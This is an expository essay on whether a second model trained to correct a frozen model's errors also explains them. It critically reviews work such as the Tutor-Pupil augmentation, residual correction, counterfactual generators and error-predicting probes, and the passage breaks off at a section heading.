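# Whether a second model that corrects a primary model's errors also explains them

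## What does it mean for a second model to explain another model's errors?

Engineers have long known how to reduce a trained machine-learning model's errors without changing the model, by training a second model on the cases the first gets wrong. More recently, researchers have examined how the second model corrects the first and taken that as an explanation of why the first model was wrong. But a method can correct errors well without explaining them.

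Biparva, Schoukens and Materassi (2026), in *The Tutor-Pupil Augmentation*, trained a logistic regression classifier on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of the handwritten digits 0 to 9. For each digit, logistic regression multiplies the image's 784 pixels by learned weights and adds up the products, then picks the digit with the highest total. The classifier got 91% of the test images right. They then froze it and trained a neural network to alter each image slightly before it reached the classifier, which raised the score to 98.5%. The network makes its alterations through an autoencoder, a model that compresses an image to 32 numbers and redraws it from them. Redrawing smooths the strokes, which might help by itself, but redrawing alone raised the score only to 91.7%. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from the learned alterations. In one example from the paper, the network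 closes the broken loop of a 0 that the classifier had labelled a 9.

The frozen classifier is the *primary model*, the fixed model whose errors someone wants to explain. The network that alters the images is a *second model*, which is trained after the primary model, without changing it, to predict, correct or describe its errors. This network is also a *corrector* because its alterations make the result correct. An *error predictor* only estimates how likely the primary model is to be wrong on an input. Many second models learn from the *residual*, the true value minus the primary model's prediction. If a model values a house at 300,000 and the house sells for 340,000, the residual is 40,000.

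### Where the second model attaches

The digit network slightly changes the input image, and the primary model then runs its usual computation on the result. Biparva and colleagues like this arrangement mainly because a person can look at the correction.

More commonly, the second model corrects the primary model's output. For example, one model estimates a house's price, a second estimates the residual, and their sum is the final estimate. Biparva and colleagues object that this shows how far off the primary model was but little about why, because an opaque second model dominates the answer where the primary model does badly. *From Residuals to Reasons* (2026) describes one way to address this objection. A language model writes a hypothesis in words about what the primary model is missing and turns it into a formula that adjusts the prediction. It then revises both using the cases where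 the adjusted prediction is still wrong.

A corrector can also attach to the middle of a neural network, at the activations, which are the numbers one layer passes to the next. *Safe Error Correction for Language Models* (2026) describes a small module trained on the error patterns of a frozen language model, Gemma 4 E2B. Modules of this kind can only add to the model's activations or output scores. The best version corrected about 53% of the errors. LoRA, a common retraining method that modifies the weights inside the layers, corrected 83% but lowered the model's performance on other capabilities by 17 to 75 percentage points. Retraining has another drawback for explaining the errors, because the model that now answers correctly is different from the one that made them.

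Some language models write out intermediate steps, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. A corrector can also edit these steps. It can rewrite the line where the arithmetic goes wrong, and the primary model then continues from the new line.

An error predictor predicts when the primary model will be wrong, without changing the model or its answers. Some predictors read only the question. Gao, Singh and Mooney (2022), in *Towards Automated Error Analysis*, trained one that produces readable rules about the errors of ViLBERT, a system that answers questions about pictures. One rule covers questions that begin with "what" and ask about a letter, and ViLBERT gets 82.7% of those wrong. Other predictors use a *probe*, a small classifier that detects a single property, such as whether the answer is wrong, from the primary model's activations.

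### Location, repair and cause

Someone who asks why a model got an answer wrong may want to know which inputs it gets wrong and what they have in common, what change would have corrected the answer, or what process inside the model produced it. The definition of error analysis that Gao and colleagues cite covers both where errors occur and what causes them, since the engineer must examine misclassified examples and understand the underlying causes. Gao and colleagues also warn that an analyst can mistake a feature for the root cause of failure when that feature also appears in the successes.

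The results of Gao and colleagues show that a rule can locate a model's errors without identifying their cause. One of their rules picks out questions about where an item of clothing is. The error rate on these questions is 100%, though they make up a very small share of the data. In the example they print, the question is where the boys in soccer uniforms are. ViLBERT answered "field", but the expected answer was "soccer field". Gao and colleagues conclude that the fault is in the scoring method, which is outside the model.

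The rules about letters, web addresses and road signs were more useful. Gao and colleagues inferred that ViLBERT could not read text in images, and they redirected the questions that the rules flagged to a system with character recognition. Accuracy on the standard test rose from 69.64% to 69.82%, a modest gain, partly because the rules flagged fewer than 4% of the questions. Still, the rules located a group of errors and the second system corrected some of them, which is some evidence that ViLBERT lacked the ability to read text. This does not explain what ViLBERT does instead. When given a picture of umbrellas with lettering on them and asked for the letters, it answered "white", and we can't tell from the rules or the repair which computation produced that answer.

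A second model that reads the primary model's internal states can detect errors without explaining them. The probes in *Physics of Language Models* (2024) detect errors in grade-school maths solutions with 99% accuracy, using a signal that appears just after the model has written which quantity it will compute next. But they don't explain why the model writes a step that its internal state already marks as a mistake, a question the paper itself raises.

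In the digit example, the corrector locates the error fairly well. Biparva and colleagues found that the handwriting departs from the standard form in almost all of the corrected examples they examined. The corrector also supplies a repair, such as closing the loop of a 0. But the cause of the error is a fact about the classifier's weights, and closing the loop could make the classifier accept the 0 under several different explanations. The pixels in the gap may carry large weights in favour of 0, so leaving them blank caused the error. Stray ink elsewhere may have counted heavily towards 9, and closing the loop merely outweighed it. Or the whole digit may have been a few pixels off centre. Rudin and Carlson (2019) note in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* that logistic regression on images is highly sensitive to slight shifts.

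Biparva and colleagues reply that the corrections agree with the known weakness of logistic regression, which does not model spatial structure and so performs poorly on distorted digits. The agreement exists but is weak support, because they knew the weakness beforehand and a well-formed digit should be easier than a malformed one for almost any classifier. With logistic regression, one can settle the question directly by multiplying the pixels by the weights and looking at the products. This does not work for deep networks, which are the models people most want explained.

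Evidence about what causes a model's errors has to come from the model's own parts. Interpretability researchers look for *circuits*, small sets of a network's components that are supposed to carry out a given task. A circuit can match nearly all of a model's correct answers and still miss most of its errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested a published circuit on 26,000 fresh examples, 225 of which the full language model got wrong. The circuit agreed with the model on 99.34% of the cases the model got right but reproduced only 14.22% of its errors. Adding 63 more components, each an attention head (a unit that moves information between words) at a specified position, raised the share of errors reproduced to 75.11% and lowered agreement on the correct cases to 98.93%. A cruder alternative, a single bias term tuned to the same agreement on correct cases, reproduced only 20.44%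 of the errors.

Correcting an error can sometimes come close to identifying its cause. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that experts have named, then bases its final answer on them. If an expert corrects a wrong concept and the answer becomes right, the correction has worked through the same process the model uses to reach its answers. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites an experiment in which such corrections significantly improved a model's predictions of knee osteoarthritis from X-rays. However, experts must draw up the list of concepts in advance, and the list does not transfer easily to other tasks.

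### Convincing and faithful explanations

Corrections are an alternative to older kinds of explanation. An *attribution* gives each input feature a share of the model's output; for an image, it is usually a heatmap over the pixels. A *counterfactual explanation* is a small change to one input that would have changed the output, such as the extra income that would have got a refused loan approved. An altered digit resembles a counterfactual, but the network that produces it learned its alterations from the whole training set and alters every image.

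A *surrogate model* is a simpler model trained to imitate the primary model's outputs, including its errors, whereas a corrector is trained to produce the correct outputs.

Any of these may convince its reader, but a *faithful* explanation has to match the process that produced the output. Rudin and Carlson describe an explanation that was convincing but not faithful. It concerned COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to score the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear surrogate to COMPAS scores, found a statistically significant coefficient for race, and concluded that COMPAS depends on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. But COMPAS seems to depend on age nonlinearly, which a linear model cannot capture. Rudin and Carlson report that once analysts accounted for this, they found no evidence for ProPublica's claim. The surrogate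 had relied on race, which was correlated with what COMPAS used.

Heatmaps can also be poor explanations. Rudin and Carlson show two heatmaps for the same photograph, one explaining why it might be a Siberian husky and the other why it might be a musical instrument, and the two are essentially the same. They acknowledge that heatmaps occasionally expose a real fault, such as when a network classifies an object from the wrong part of the picture.

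By comparison a redrawn digit is very easy to take in. That makes it convincing, and its faithfulness needs separate evidence.

### From boosting to diagnosis

The practice of training one model on another's errors comes from *boosting*, a method for improving accuracy. Freund and Schapire (1999), in *A Short Introduction to Boosting*, describe the best-known version, AdaBoost, which they introduced in 1995. It trains a series of weak classifiers, each only somewhat better than guessing. After each round, the algorithm raises the weight of the training examples that the latest classifier got wrong and lowers the weight of the others, so that the next classifier is trained mainly to get the hard cases right. The final answer is a weighted vote of the classifiers. The first experiments with boosting were on character recognition, and Freund and Schapire print the digits that had the most weight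 after 4, 12 and 25 rounds. They use these digits only to show where the errors are.

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, showed that for numerical predictions under squared error, boosting amounts to repeatedly fitting residuals. The procedure starts from the average of the true values. It subtracts the current prediction from each true value, fits a small decision tree to the differences, adds a multiple of that tree to the prediction, and repeats, leaving earlier trees unchanged. Boosting therefore already trained a later model on the errors of a fixed one. But Friedman was not interested in the fixed model for its own sake, and his interpretation tools apply to the finished sum.

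*Fibres of Failure* (2018) sorts a neural network's errors into groups, or failure modes, and trains a classifier to recognise each mode in new data. When the classifier recognises one, the true label from that group replaces the network's answer. Statistical tests also identify the features that distinguish a failure mode, which developers can use to inspect and redesign the network. Biparva and colleagues go further and call their corrector a "diagnostic instrument".

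### The claim and the case against it

The strong claim is that a successful correction reveals something about the primary model's inner workings, so a reader can infer from the change what went wrong. Biparva and colleagues base this claim on the primary model staying fixed and on a penalty that discourages the corrector from changing more than it needs to. Their argument has some merit, because during training the error signal passes through the frozen classifier before reaching the corrector, so the corrector's changes must depend to some degree on what that classifier responds to.

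The objection is that the second model may have learned the task and very little about the primary model. The digit corrector trains on the true labels, so it could learn to tell a malformed 0 from a 9 and redraw it as a better 0, which most classifiers would then label correctly. The redrawn image would be just as persuasive, but it would show what a 0 looks like without showing why the primary model misclassified the original.

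Work on error predictors suggests this worry is serious. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained large language models to predict whether an answer to an exam question would be correct. From the question alone, Llama3-70B predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, while Qwen2.5-72B, an unrelated model trained on the same task, predicted Llama's with 78.2%. When the predictors also received the answers, Qwen judged Llama's answers better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the correct answers, since it scores 83.5% on the exam against Llama's 78.3%.

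In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict one model's errors, some on that model's own activations and some on another model's. Across all questions, the two kinds mostly did about equally well. But the models they compared succeed and fail together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe can do well just by detecting which questions are hard for both models. On the questions where two models differed, using a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. Some information about errors is therefore specific to the model that makes them, at least when it has to recall a fact, but it is a small part of what an error predictor uses.

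These experiments concern prediction, and a corrector could conceivably depend more on the primary model than a predictor does. One could test this by replacing the primary model with a different classifier, retraining the corrector, and comparing its alterations. If the corrector closes the same loop in a 0 whichever classifier it is trained with, the correction depends mostly on what zeros look like. Biparva and colleagues do not report such a test.

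## What does a model that corrects the input reveal?

In Biparva and colleagues' Tutor-Pupil scheme, the Pupil is the primary model and the Tutor, a neural network, is the corrector. They tried it on three Pupils: a box drawn around points on a plane, the ideal gas law, and the logistic regression on handwritten digits. The box and the gas law are simple enough to check by hand, so they are good cases for finding out what the Tutor's changes depend on.

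### How the Tutor learns

Call the input x, the correct answer y, the Pupil f and the Tutor's change ε. The Pupil computes f(x + ε) instead of f(x), and training adjusts the Tutor's weights to make the following sum as small as possible over the training set:

L(y, f(x + ε)) + λ‖ε‖²

L is an ordinary classification loss, which is high when the Pupil's answer to the altered input is wrong. ‖ε‖² is the sum of the squared changes to the input's features, and λ sets how heavily the loss penalizes large changes. The Tutor could change an input without limit if λ were zero, and would leave every input unchanged if λ were enormous.

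Training the Tutor to reduce L requires calculating how the Pupil's output would respond to a slightly different input. By the chain rule, the effect of one Tutor weight on the loss is a product of three slopes: how the loss changes with the Pupil's output, how that output changes with the Pupil's input, and how the Tutor's change to the input varies with the weight. The second slope depends on the Pupil, so the gradient has to pass through the Pupil, even though the training algorithm never uses it to update the Pupil's weights. Without that slope, the loss would show that an answer was wrong but not which way to move the input.

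Biparva and colleagues prefer correcting the input to correcting the output because ε is in the units of the input and every final answer still comes from the Pupil's own rule. But this only partly answers their objection to an opaque second model, because there is still an opaque network, now placed before the Pupil. When the Pupil would have been wrong without the correction, the Tutor's change determines the answer. A reader can see that change without knowing why the Tutor made it for this input and not for a similar one.

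### Moving points out of a box

In the first experiment each data point has two features, x1 and x2, and a label of 0 or 1. The Pupil labels a point 1 if it lies inside a rectangular box and 0 if it lies outside. A box can't follow the true boundary exactly, so the Pupil mislabels some points near the edges.

Biparva and colleagues call this Pupil a shallow decision tree. A real decision tree would be useless for training a Tutor, because its output is constant on either side of each threshold, so its slope is zero. They instead multiply four sigmoids, S-shaped functions that rise from 0 to 1, one for each side of the box. Each sigmoid is close to 1 on the inner side of its edge, so the product is close to 1 only inside the box. The fitted box runs from 1.2 to 2.87 on x1 and from 1.43 to 2.36 on x2. Its edges are steep, with each sigmoid rising from 0.5 at the edge to 0.996 just 0.05 inside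 it.

With the Tutor, average test accuracy rose from 0.859 to 0.971, or about 11 percentage points. The paper gives the gain as about 13%, which is the relative increase. A significance test gave a very small p-value, but it assumes that the runs are independent, and they reused the same data through cross-validation. The gain is large enough that this hardly matters.

The loss per sample moved the other way, rising on test data from 0.44 to 1.04 with the Tutor (standard deviation 2.66). The paper doesn't comment on this. The reported loss may include the penalty for making corrections. Or the Tutor may have left a few points far on the wrong side of a decision boundary, since this kind of loss penalizes confident mistakes most. In that case some of the corrections are badly wrong, and someone reading the correction for a new point can't tell whether it is one of these without knowing the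 label.

The paper gives numbers for only one correction, and they seem to contain a sign error. The point (2.05, 1.5) has the true label 0 but lies inside the box. The paper reports that the Tutor moves it by (−0.0082, +0.0960) and the Pupil then labels it 0. But that move takes it to (2.0418, 1.5960), further inside the box, where the Pupil would still output almost exactly 1. If the x2 shift were negative, x2 would be 1.404, just below the box's bottom edge at 1.43, and the Pupil would output about 0.05. This is probably a misprint and doesn't affect the accuracy figures.

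The corrected example also shows that the direction and length of a correction come from the Pupil. The smallest move that takes a point out of the Pupil's box runs straight to the nearest side, which for this point is the bottom, 0.07 away. The true boundary only determines which points need to move. A point labelled 0 just above the bottom edge would move down whatever the shape of the true boundary nearby, so the direction doesn't show how the boundary ought to bend, although Biparva and colleagues take it as a hint. The set of points that move is more informative, because where many leave the box through the same stretch of edge, the box is too big there.

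### Shrinking the volume of a gas

The ideal gas law predicts pressure as P = nRT/V, where n is the amount of gas, T is the temperature, V is the volume and R is a constant. It treats particles as points with no size. Biparva and colleagues tested it against a simulation of round particles with a nonzero radius in a square two-dimensional container. The simulation finds the next collision, moves every particle forward to that moment, updates the velocities of the particles involved, and repeats. Temperature is the particles' average kinetic energy, and pressure comes from the momentum they transfer to the walls. The experiment combines 15 volumes with 8 temperatures, giving 120 data points.

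The law predicts pressure well at large volumes but underestimates it at small ones, increasingly so as the gas gets hotter. The Tutor outputs changes to the volume and temperature, and the law then calculates the pressure from the altered values. In the paper's plot, the resulting pressures follow the simulated ones almost perfectly, though the paper doesn't report a numerical error.

The largest changes occur at small volumes, where the Tutor makes the volume smaller still. The physical explanation that Biparva and colleagues give is that a particle's centre can't get closer to a wall than the particle's radius, so the particles have less room than the container's full volume. Physicists already have an equation that allows for this, the van der Waals equation:

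P = nRT/(V − b) − a/V²

Here b is the volume that the particles themselves take up, and a accounts for the attraction between them. Biparva and colleagues show this equation beside the corrected gas law in their conference slides, and b clearly resembles the Tutor's reduction in volume.

This is the best evidence of the three experiments that corrections can point to a cause. The experimenters knew what the law was missing, because they had given the particles a size, and the Tutor's main change was in the right place and the right direction. But the law was missing only one effect, since the simulated particles don't attract each other, so the experiment can't show whether a Tutor would separate two. Raising the temperature instead of reducing the volume would also have raised the predicted pressure. Biparva and colleagues did not repeat the simulation with larger particles to see whether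 the reduction in volume grew. They suggest that a program that searches for equations could recover something like the van der Waals equation from the corrections, but they did not run one.

Such a search could also go wrong in a way that has nothing to do with the gas. In the van der Waals equation b is constant, so the volume should shrink by the same amount in every container. The Tutor shrinks it more in small containers. Biparva and colleagues see an opportunity here, since corrections that vary with volume and temperature might give a richer model than constants do. But the penalty on large changes would produce the same pattern. Suppose the true reduction is exactly b and the Tutor can change only the volume. For small changes, the error in the pressure is g(ε + b), where g = nRT/V² measures how strongly the pressure responds to the volume. The Tutor then minimises

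g²(ε + b)² + λε²

and the minimum is at ε = −b·g²/(g² + λ). When the gas is compressed, g is large and the Tutor applies nearly the whole of b. In a big container g is small, so the error in pressure is too slight to justify the price of correcting it, and ε shrinks towards zero. By this formula, a Tutor that applied 95% of b at a volume of 15,000 would apply only 13% of it at 50,000 and the same temperature. An equation fitted to those corrections would have a volume term that fades as the container grows, although the true one stays the same.

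### Redrawing digits

A correction depends on both the Pupil and the truth that the labels record. In the box and gas law experiments, everyone can see what the Pupil does, so the rest of the correction can be attributed to the data. Biparva and colleagues use the corrections in these two experiments to learn about the data or the physical world. When the Pupil is too complicated to read, they reverse the inference and treat the corrections as evidence about the Pupil's "inner workings". They test this reversed inference only in the digit experiment.

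They decided against changing the 784 pixels directly, which would be slow to compute and prone to overfitting. Instead the Tutor works inside a variational autoencoder, whose encoder turns an image x into a code z and whose decoder draws an image from a code. Unlike a plain autoencoder, it is trained so that similar codes give similar images and the codes in between also give plausible ones. The Tutor changes z to z′, the decoder draws a new image x′ from z′, and the logistic regression classifies x′. With the autoencoder and the classifier both frozen, they trained the Tutor on a loss with three parts:

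L(y, f(x′)) + λ₁·KL(z′ ‖ z) + λ₂‖x′ − x‖²

The first part is the classification loss again. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it keeps the new code close to what the encoder produced. The third part keeps the new image close to the old one, pixel by pixel. Biparva and colleagues chose λ₁ and λ₂ by trial.

The rise in accuracy means that the classifier gets about 750 more of the 10,000 MNIST test images right with the Tutor than alone. This is a net figure, because the Tutor also alters the images that the classifier already had right, and the paper doesn't report how many of those the classifier then got wrong.

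The Tutor doesn't receive the label of a test image, so it has to use the image's code alone to produce a change that leads to the right answer. The logistic regression has the same weights that gave it 91%, so the ability to recognise the remaining digits must come from the encoder and the Tutor. This supports the objection that a corrector may mostly learn the task.

The corrections look readable for a similar reason. For logistic regression, one can calculate the smallest correction exactly. To choose between 0 and 9, the classifier compares two weighted sums of the same pixels. The smallest squared change that switches its choice from 9 to 0 is a multiple of one fixed pattern, the weights for 0 minus the weights for 9. As long as no third digit scores higher and the pixels can take any value, this pattern is the same for every 0 that the classifier mistakes for a 9. It depends only on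 the classifier, not on where the loop in a particular 0 is broken. The Tutor closes the loop because its changes have to pass through a decoder that has learned to draw digits. Biparva and colleagues acknowledge how much the result depends on the decoder, and expect that a plain autoencoder would make a good result much less likely.

Correcting an input can also fix an error when nothing is wrong with the primary model. *A Teacher-Student Markov Decision Process-based Framework for Online Correctional Learning* (Lourenço, Winqvist and colleagues, 2021) describes a teacher that knows the truth about a system and alters some of the observations a student receives, within a budget. In one simulation, the student estimates the probabilities of three outcomes by counting how often each appears in five random draws. Letting the teacher change a single draw reduced the student's errors considerably.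 Counting is a good method, and the errors came from unlucky samples. Lourenço and colleagues wanted better estimates and did not claim to explain the student. Some of the digit errors could be similar. If someone writes a 4 that looks just like a 9, redrawing it corrects the model's answer even though the handwriting caused the error.

### Counterfactuals computed one input at a time

Researchers were changing inputs to alter a fixed model's answers well before the Tutor. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) gives the classic recipe. Hold the model's weights fixed, choose the answer y′ that you want, and search for a new input x′ that makes the following sum small:

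λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here d measures the distance from the original input, and the search raises λ until the model's answer is close enough to y′. This objective is nearly the same as the Tutor's loss. But the search adjusts the input and starts over for each case, whereas the Tutor's training adjusts a network that can then handle any input in one pass. The search also needs someone to supply the desired answer, which the Tutor has to infer.

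The distance measure strongly affects the result. The 2017 paper trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their previous grades, their entrance exam score and their race, which the dataset codes as 0 for white and 1 for black. It then searched for the smallest change to a student's inputs that would produce an average prediction. With the plain sum of squares as the distance, the search gave one black student slightly higher grades, a slightly higher exam score and a race of −0.3. The paper recommends dividing each change by how much that feature usually varies and adding up the absolute values, which tends to leave most features unchanged. The Tutor also uses the plain sum of squares, ‖ε‖².

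A race of −0.3 is meaningless, but changing the race changed the prediction, so the prediction depends on race. The 2017 paper points out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because a counterfactual shows only some of the things a decision depends on. Similarly, if changing a feature on its own repairs an answer, the primary model is sensitive to that feature, but the features that the corrector left unchanged may matter just as much, and one of them may have caused the error.

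In images, a search of this kind often finds *adversarial perturbations*, which are changes too faint for a person to notice that still switch the model's answer. The 2017 paper suggests that these altered images lie slightly outside the space of real images, and concludes that a counterfactual must be a possible input as well as close to the original. The variational autoencoder helps the Tutor meet this requirement.

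*Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers* (Kuriabov, Miller and Li, 2026) starts from an input that a fixed classifier gets wrong and searches for a small change that leads to the true label. The method adds a penalty on each pair of features that change together, low if the two are correlated in the data and high if they are not. On a set of 8-by-8 images of digits, a squared penalty alone changed 55.3 of the 64 pixels on average, a penalty that counts the changed pixels reduced this to 29.8, and the penalty on pairs reduced it to 2.7. The classifier and the target label were the same in all three cases, so the number of pixels that appear responsible for an error depends heavily on the penalty.

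Kuriabov and colleagues say that their method identifies the underlying causes of misclassification. Their experiments measure how many features change, how large the changes are and how well the changed features belong together. They score the last of these with the same weights that they use in the penalty. For photographs of flowers, they use a penalty that favours changes near the edges of objects, and find that the changes are nearer to edges than those made by rival methods. This confirms that the penalty works, but not that the classifier went wrong because of anything at those edges.

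### Correctors trained on the whole dataset

Biparva and colleagues claim that their corrections are "inherently more global" than counterfactuals, because the Tutor trains on the whole dataset and so learns broad patterns of error. This is a fair contrast with methods that run a new search for every input, but counterfactual generators trained on whole datasets have existed since at least 2020. In *CounteRGAN*, Nemirovsky, Thiebaut and colleagues (2020) trained a network that outputs a change to add to the input of a fixed classifier. A second network, trained to tell real data from altered data, pushes the changes towards realistic results. The generator is similar to the Tutor, except that it targets a class chosen in advance instead of the correct one. Once trained, it produced counterfactuals between 50 and 90,000 times faster than the searches it replaced.

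Nemirovsky and colleagues also describe a version for classifiers whose gradients are unavailable. It uses the classifier's scores only to give more weight to real examples that the classifier confidently places in the target class. They prove that, under ideal training and leaving aside the penalty on large changes, the generator's outputs end up distributed like those weighted examples. The generator therefore learns to produce typical members of the class as the classifier sees it, which reveals little about what went wrong with any particular input. *DiCoFlex* (2025) trains its generator only on labelled data and doesn't use the classifier when it runs, so anything the generator reveals about the classifier must already be in the labels.

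Other recent work deliberately makes the changes less specific to one model. Counterfactuals fitted to a single model often stop working when developers retrain it from a different random starting point. *AVCG* (Duell, Jimenez Rodriguez and Albarracin, 2026) therefore trains a generator against many variants of a classifier at once, made by switching off different parts of the network. One version keeps only the variants that perform nearly as well as the best. A change that works on all of them is better advice for someone who has been refused a loan, because it will probably still work after the classifier is retrained. But it is worse evidence for an engineer who wants to know why this classifier made this mistake, because a change that works on every reasonable classifier mostly reflects the data they all learned from.

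*Test-Time Collective Action* (Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager, 2026) describes an extreme form of global correction, in which every image in a class gets the same change. The method is for users of an online image classifier that does badly on their kind of picture. They can't retrain the classifier or see its gradients, so they pool their queries, train five imitations of it on its answers, and use the imitations' gradients instead. With these they compute one faint pattern for each class, which users add to their pictures of that class before uploading them. On three image datasets, this closed most of the accuracy gap for the worst-served groups.

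Bhange and colleagues offer the patterns as a remedy, not an explanation. They fit the pattern for a class on images that the imitations already assign to that class, so they need no examples of the error they want to fix. The pattern raises the score of the right class enough to outweigh whatever favored a wrong one. A correction this global can repair a large share of the errors without containing any information about what those errors have in common.

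Training on the whole dataset doesn't give a reader a general account of the errors either, because someone still has to put the corrections together. In the gas experiment, Biparva and colleagues plotted all the changes on one chart, and the pattern at small volumes is clear. For the digits, they printed nine of the several hundred corrected images and described what they noticed. They didn't show, for instance, the average change to all the 4s that the classifier mistook for 9s, which would be a direct way to look for a general pattern. They also proposed using a Tutor to expose bias, since it might learn to undo the influence of a misleading feature in the training data, but they didn't test this.

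### Redrawn digits and heatmaps

The other claim concerns SHAP, a widely used attribution method. For each of the nine digits, Biparva and colleagues show the redrawn image beside two SHAP heatmaps, one for the correct label and one for the label the classifier chose. They find the heatmaps diffuse and hard to interpret, and the redrawn digits intuitive.

The people who designed the method chose the nine images and were the only judges of them, though most readers would probably agree with their judgment. They did not run a user study, in which people might use either kind of explanation to predict what the classifier would do with new digits. They also did not test whether the corrections are faithful. A simple test would be to take other broken 0s that the classifier gets wrong, close the loops by hand, and count how many of its answers change.

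A diffuse heatmap may also be accurate, because logistic regression has no component that represents a loop or a stroke. When Biparva and colleagues say that sharpening the loop of a 0 gives a clearer view of the classifier's internal logic, they are describing that logic in terms of a shape the classifier does not represent. Someone who learned about the classifier only from the redrawn digits might well conclude that it checks whether loops are closed.

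A second network can also be trained to explain a wrong answer without correcting it. *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (2025) trains an autoencoder to mask as much of an image as possible while keeping the evidence behind a fixed classifier's decision, whether or not that decision is right. If the classifier mistook a 0 for a 9, the mask would show which pixels were enough to produce the 9, whereas the Tutor's redrawn image shows what would have produced a 0.

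## What does a model that corrects the output reveal?

Correcting a model's output takes less knowledge of the model than correcting its input. To train the Tutor, Biparva and colleagues had to calculate how a slight change to the image would change the Pupil's answer. A corrector that adds something to the Pupil's answer needs only the answer, so engineers can train one for a model whose internals they can't see, but it also learns less about those internals.

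### What the best correction contains

The notation is the same as for the Tutor, except that f now stands for any primary model. The residual is r = y − f(x). Residual correction trains a second model g to predict r from x, and the final prediction is f(x) + g(x). Under squared error, training g minimizes the average of (r − g(x))².

Take all the cases that have the same x, so that the corrector has to treat them alike, and write r̄ for their average residual. If the corrector adds g to each of them, then

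average of (r − g)² = average of (r − r̄)² + (r̄ − g)²

The first term on the right is the scatter of the residuals around their own average, and no choice of g affects it. The second term is zero when g = r̄. The best correction is therefore the average residual given x:

g(x) = E[y − f(x) | x] = E[y | x] − f(x)

If the corrector sees only some of the features, the same argument applies to the cases that agree on those features.

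The best g therefore captures the systematic part of the error but not the scatter. The primary model enters the formula only through its output f(x), not through the steps that produced it. *Risk-Controlled Correction for Frozen Multimodal Models Under Missing Modalities* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves a matching result for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Under that loss, the best corrected output is the true probability of each class, given the corrector's inputs.

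The formula suggests that output correction explains little mainly because the second model, g, describes only the gap between the primary model's answers and the truth. This would be true even if anyone could read g, so opacity, which Biparva and colleagues blame, doesn't seem to be the main problem.

### Two models with the same correction

Suppose two models estimate house prices. Model A multiplies the floor area by 3,000. Model B does the same, then adds 40,000 for a garden and subtracts 40,000 for a house in the suburbs. Four houses of 100 square metres have been sold, and the two with gardens are both in the suburbs.

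| House | Garden | Location | Model A | Model B | Sale price | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Centre | 300,000 | 300,000 | 295,000 | −5,000 |
| 2 | No | Centre | 300,000 | 300,000 | 305,000 | +5,000 |
| 3 | Yes | Suburb | 300,000 | 300,000 | 330,000 | +30,000 |
| 4 | Yes | Suburb | 300,000 | 300,000 | 350,000 | +50,000 |

The best corrector is the same for both models because their residuals are the same. It adds nothing to the first two estimates and 40,000 to the other two. But if buyers pay extra for gardens and don't mind the suburbs, the models are wrong for different reasons. Model A leaves out the garden, while Model B includes it but wrongly makes a deduction for the suburbs.

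Both versions of the corrector fit the four sales equally well, but they give different results for a fifth house, which has a garden, is in the centre and is worth 340,000. Model A estimates 300,000 and Model B estimates 340,000. If the corrector has learned to add 40,000 for a garden, it corrects Model A's estimate but raises Model B's to 380,000. If it has learned to add 40,000 for the suburbs, it changes neither estimate, so Model A's stays 40,000 too low.

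Here, someone could tell the models apart by comparing their prices for the fifth house. But two models can also give the same output for every possible input and still compute it differently, and no output corrector could distinguish such models.

### A decision tree as release notes

*Explainable and Local Correction of Classification Models Using Decision Trees* (Suzuki, Iwashita and colleagues, 2022) presents an output corrector that people can read. It is designed for a company that gets new data after its classifier is already in use and no longer has the old training data, perhaps because of privacy law. The company wants to update the classifier, change as few of its answers as possible, and tell users what changed, as software companies do in release notes.

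The classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. The corrector is a decision tree, which sorts an input through a series of questions, such as whether a person is under 20, until it reaches a leaf. Each leaf holds numbers to add to the scores. With s for the old scores and T(x) for the tree's additions, training minimises the sum over the new data of

−log softmax(s + T(x))_y + λ‖T(x)‖

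The first term is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the corrected scores give the true class y a high probability. The second is λ times the length of the vector of additions, which, unlike the Tutor's penalty, isn't squared. A squared penalty shrinks corrections but rarely removes them, because it almost vanishes when they are small. The unsquared length penalizes each unit of correction equally, so a leaf's additions stay at exactly zero unless the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty. Most inputs should then reach leaves that change nothing.

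The algorithm starts with one leaf that holds all the data. It repeatedly takes the leaf with the highest loss, tries splitting it on each feature at various cut points, finds the best additions for both sides, and keeps the split with the lowest total loss. In the experiments, it stopped at a depth of five splits.

A pruning step then limits the changes. It resets a leaf to zero if the leaf changes the predicted class for fewer than 1% or more than half of its cases, though Suzuki and colleagues lifted the upper limit for one dataset. It also resets a leaf when about half or more of its changes lead to a wrong class. Finally, it merges neighbouring leaves that both do nothing.

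Suzuki and colleagues compared several methods on census data, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The tree had the highest accuracy and precision but the lowest recall, because most of its changes turned a prediction of high income into one of low income. For skin lesions, the old model was a neural network that used only photographs, while the tree could also use a clinical checklist. The tree changed about 15% of the predictions, compared with more than 25% for the other methods, and had the highest ratio of errors fixed to errors introduced.

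The tree shows exactly how it corrects the old model, but the reasons for the errors have to come from elsewhere. One rule in the census tree lowers the predicted chance of a high income for married, fairly well-educated people in service jobs. Suzuki and colleagues think the old model missed this pattern because its training data contained many young people, who are less often married. They had created that imbalance themselves by sampling younger people more often. The conditions they discuss for this rule don't include age. They could have tested their explanation by retraining the old model on a balanced sample and checking whether the rule disappeared, but they don't report doing so.

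Their explanation of a skin-lesion rule is better supported. For lesions that are hard to diagnose and score high on the checklist, the rule favours a harmless mole if a doctor can feel the lesion, and melanoma if not. The old network never received the doctor's finding, though the photographs may have contained signs of a raised lesion that the network failed to use.

### Rejecting answers without replacing them

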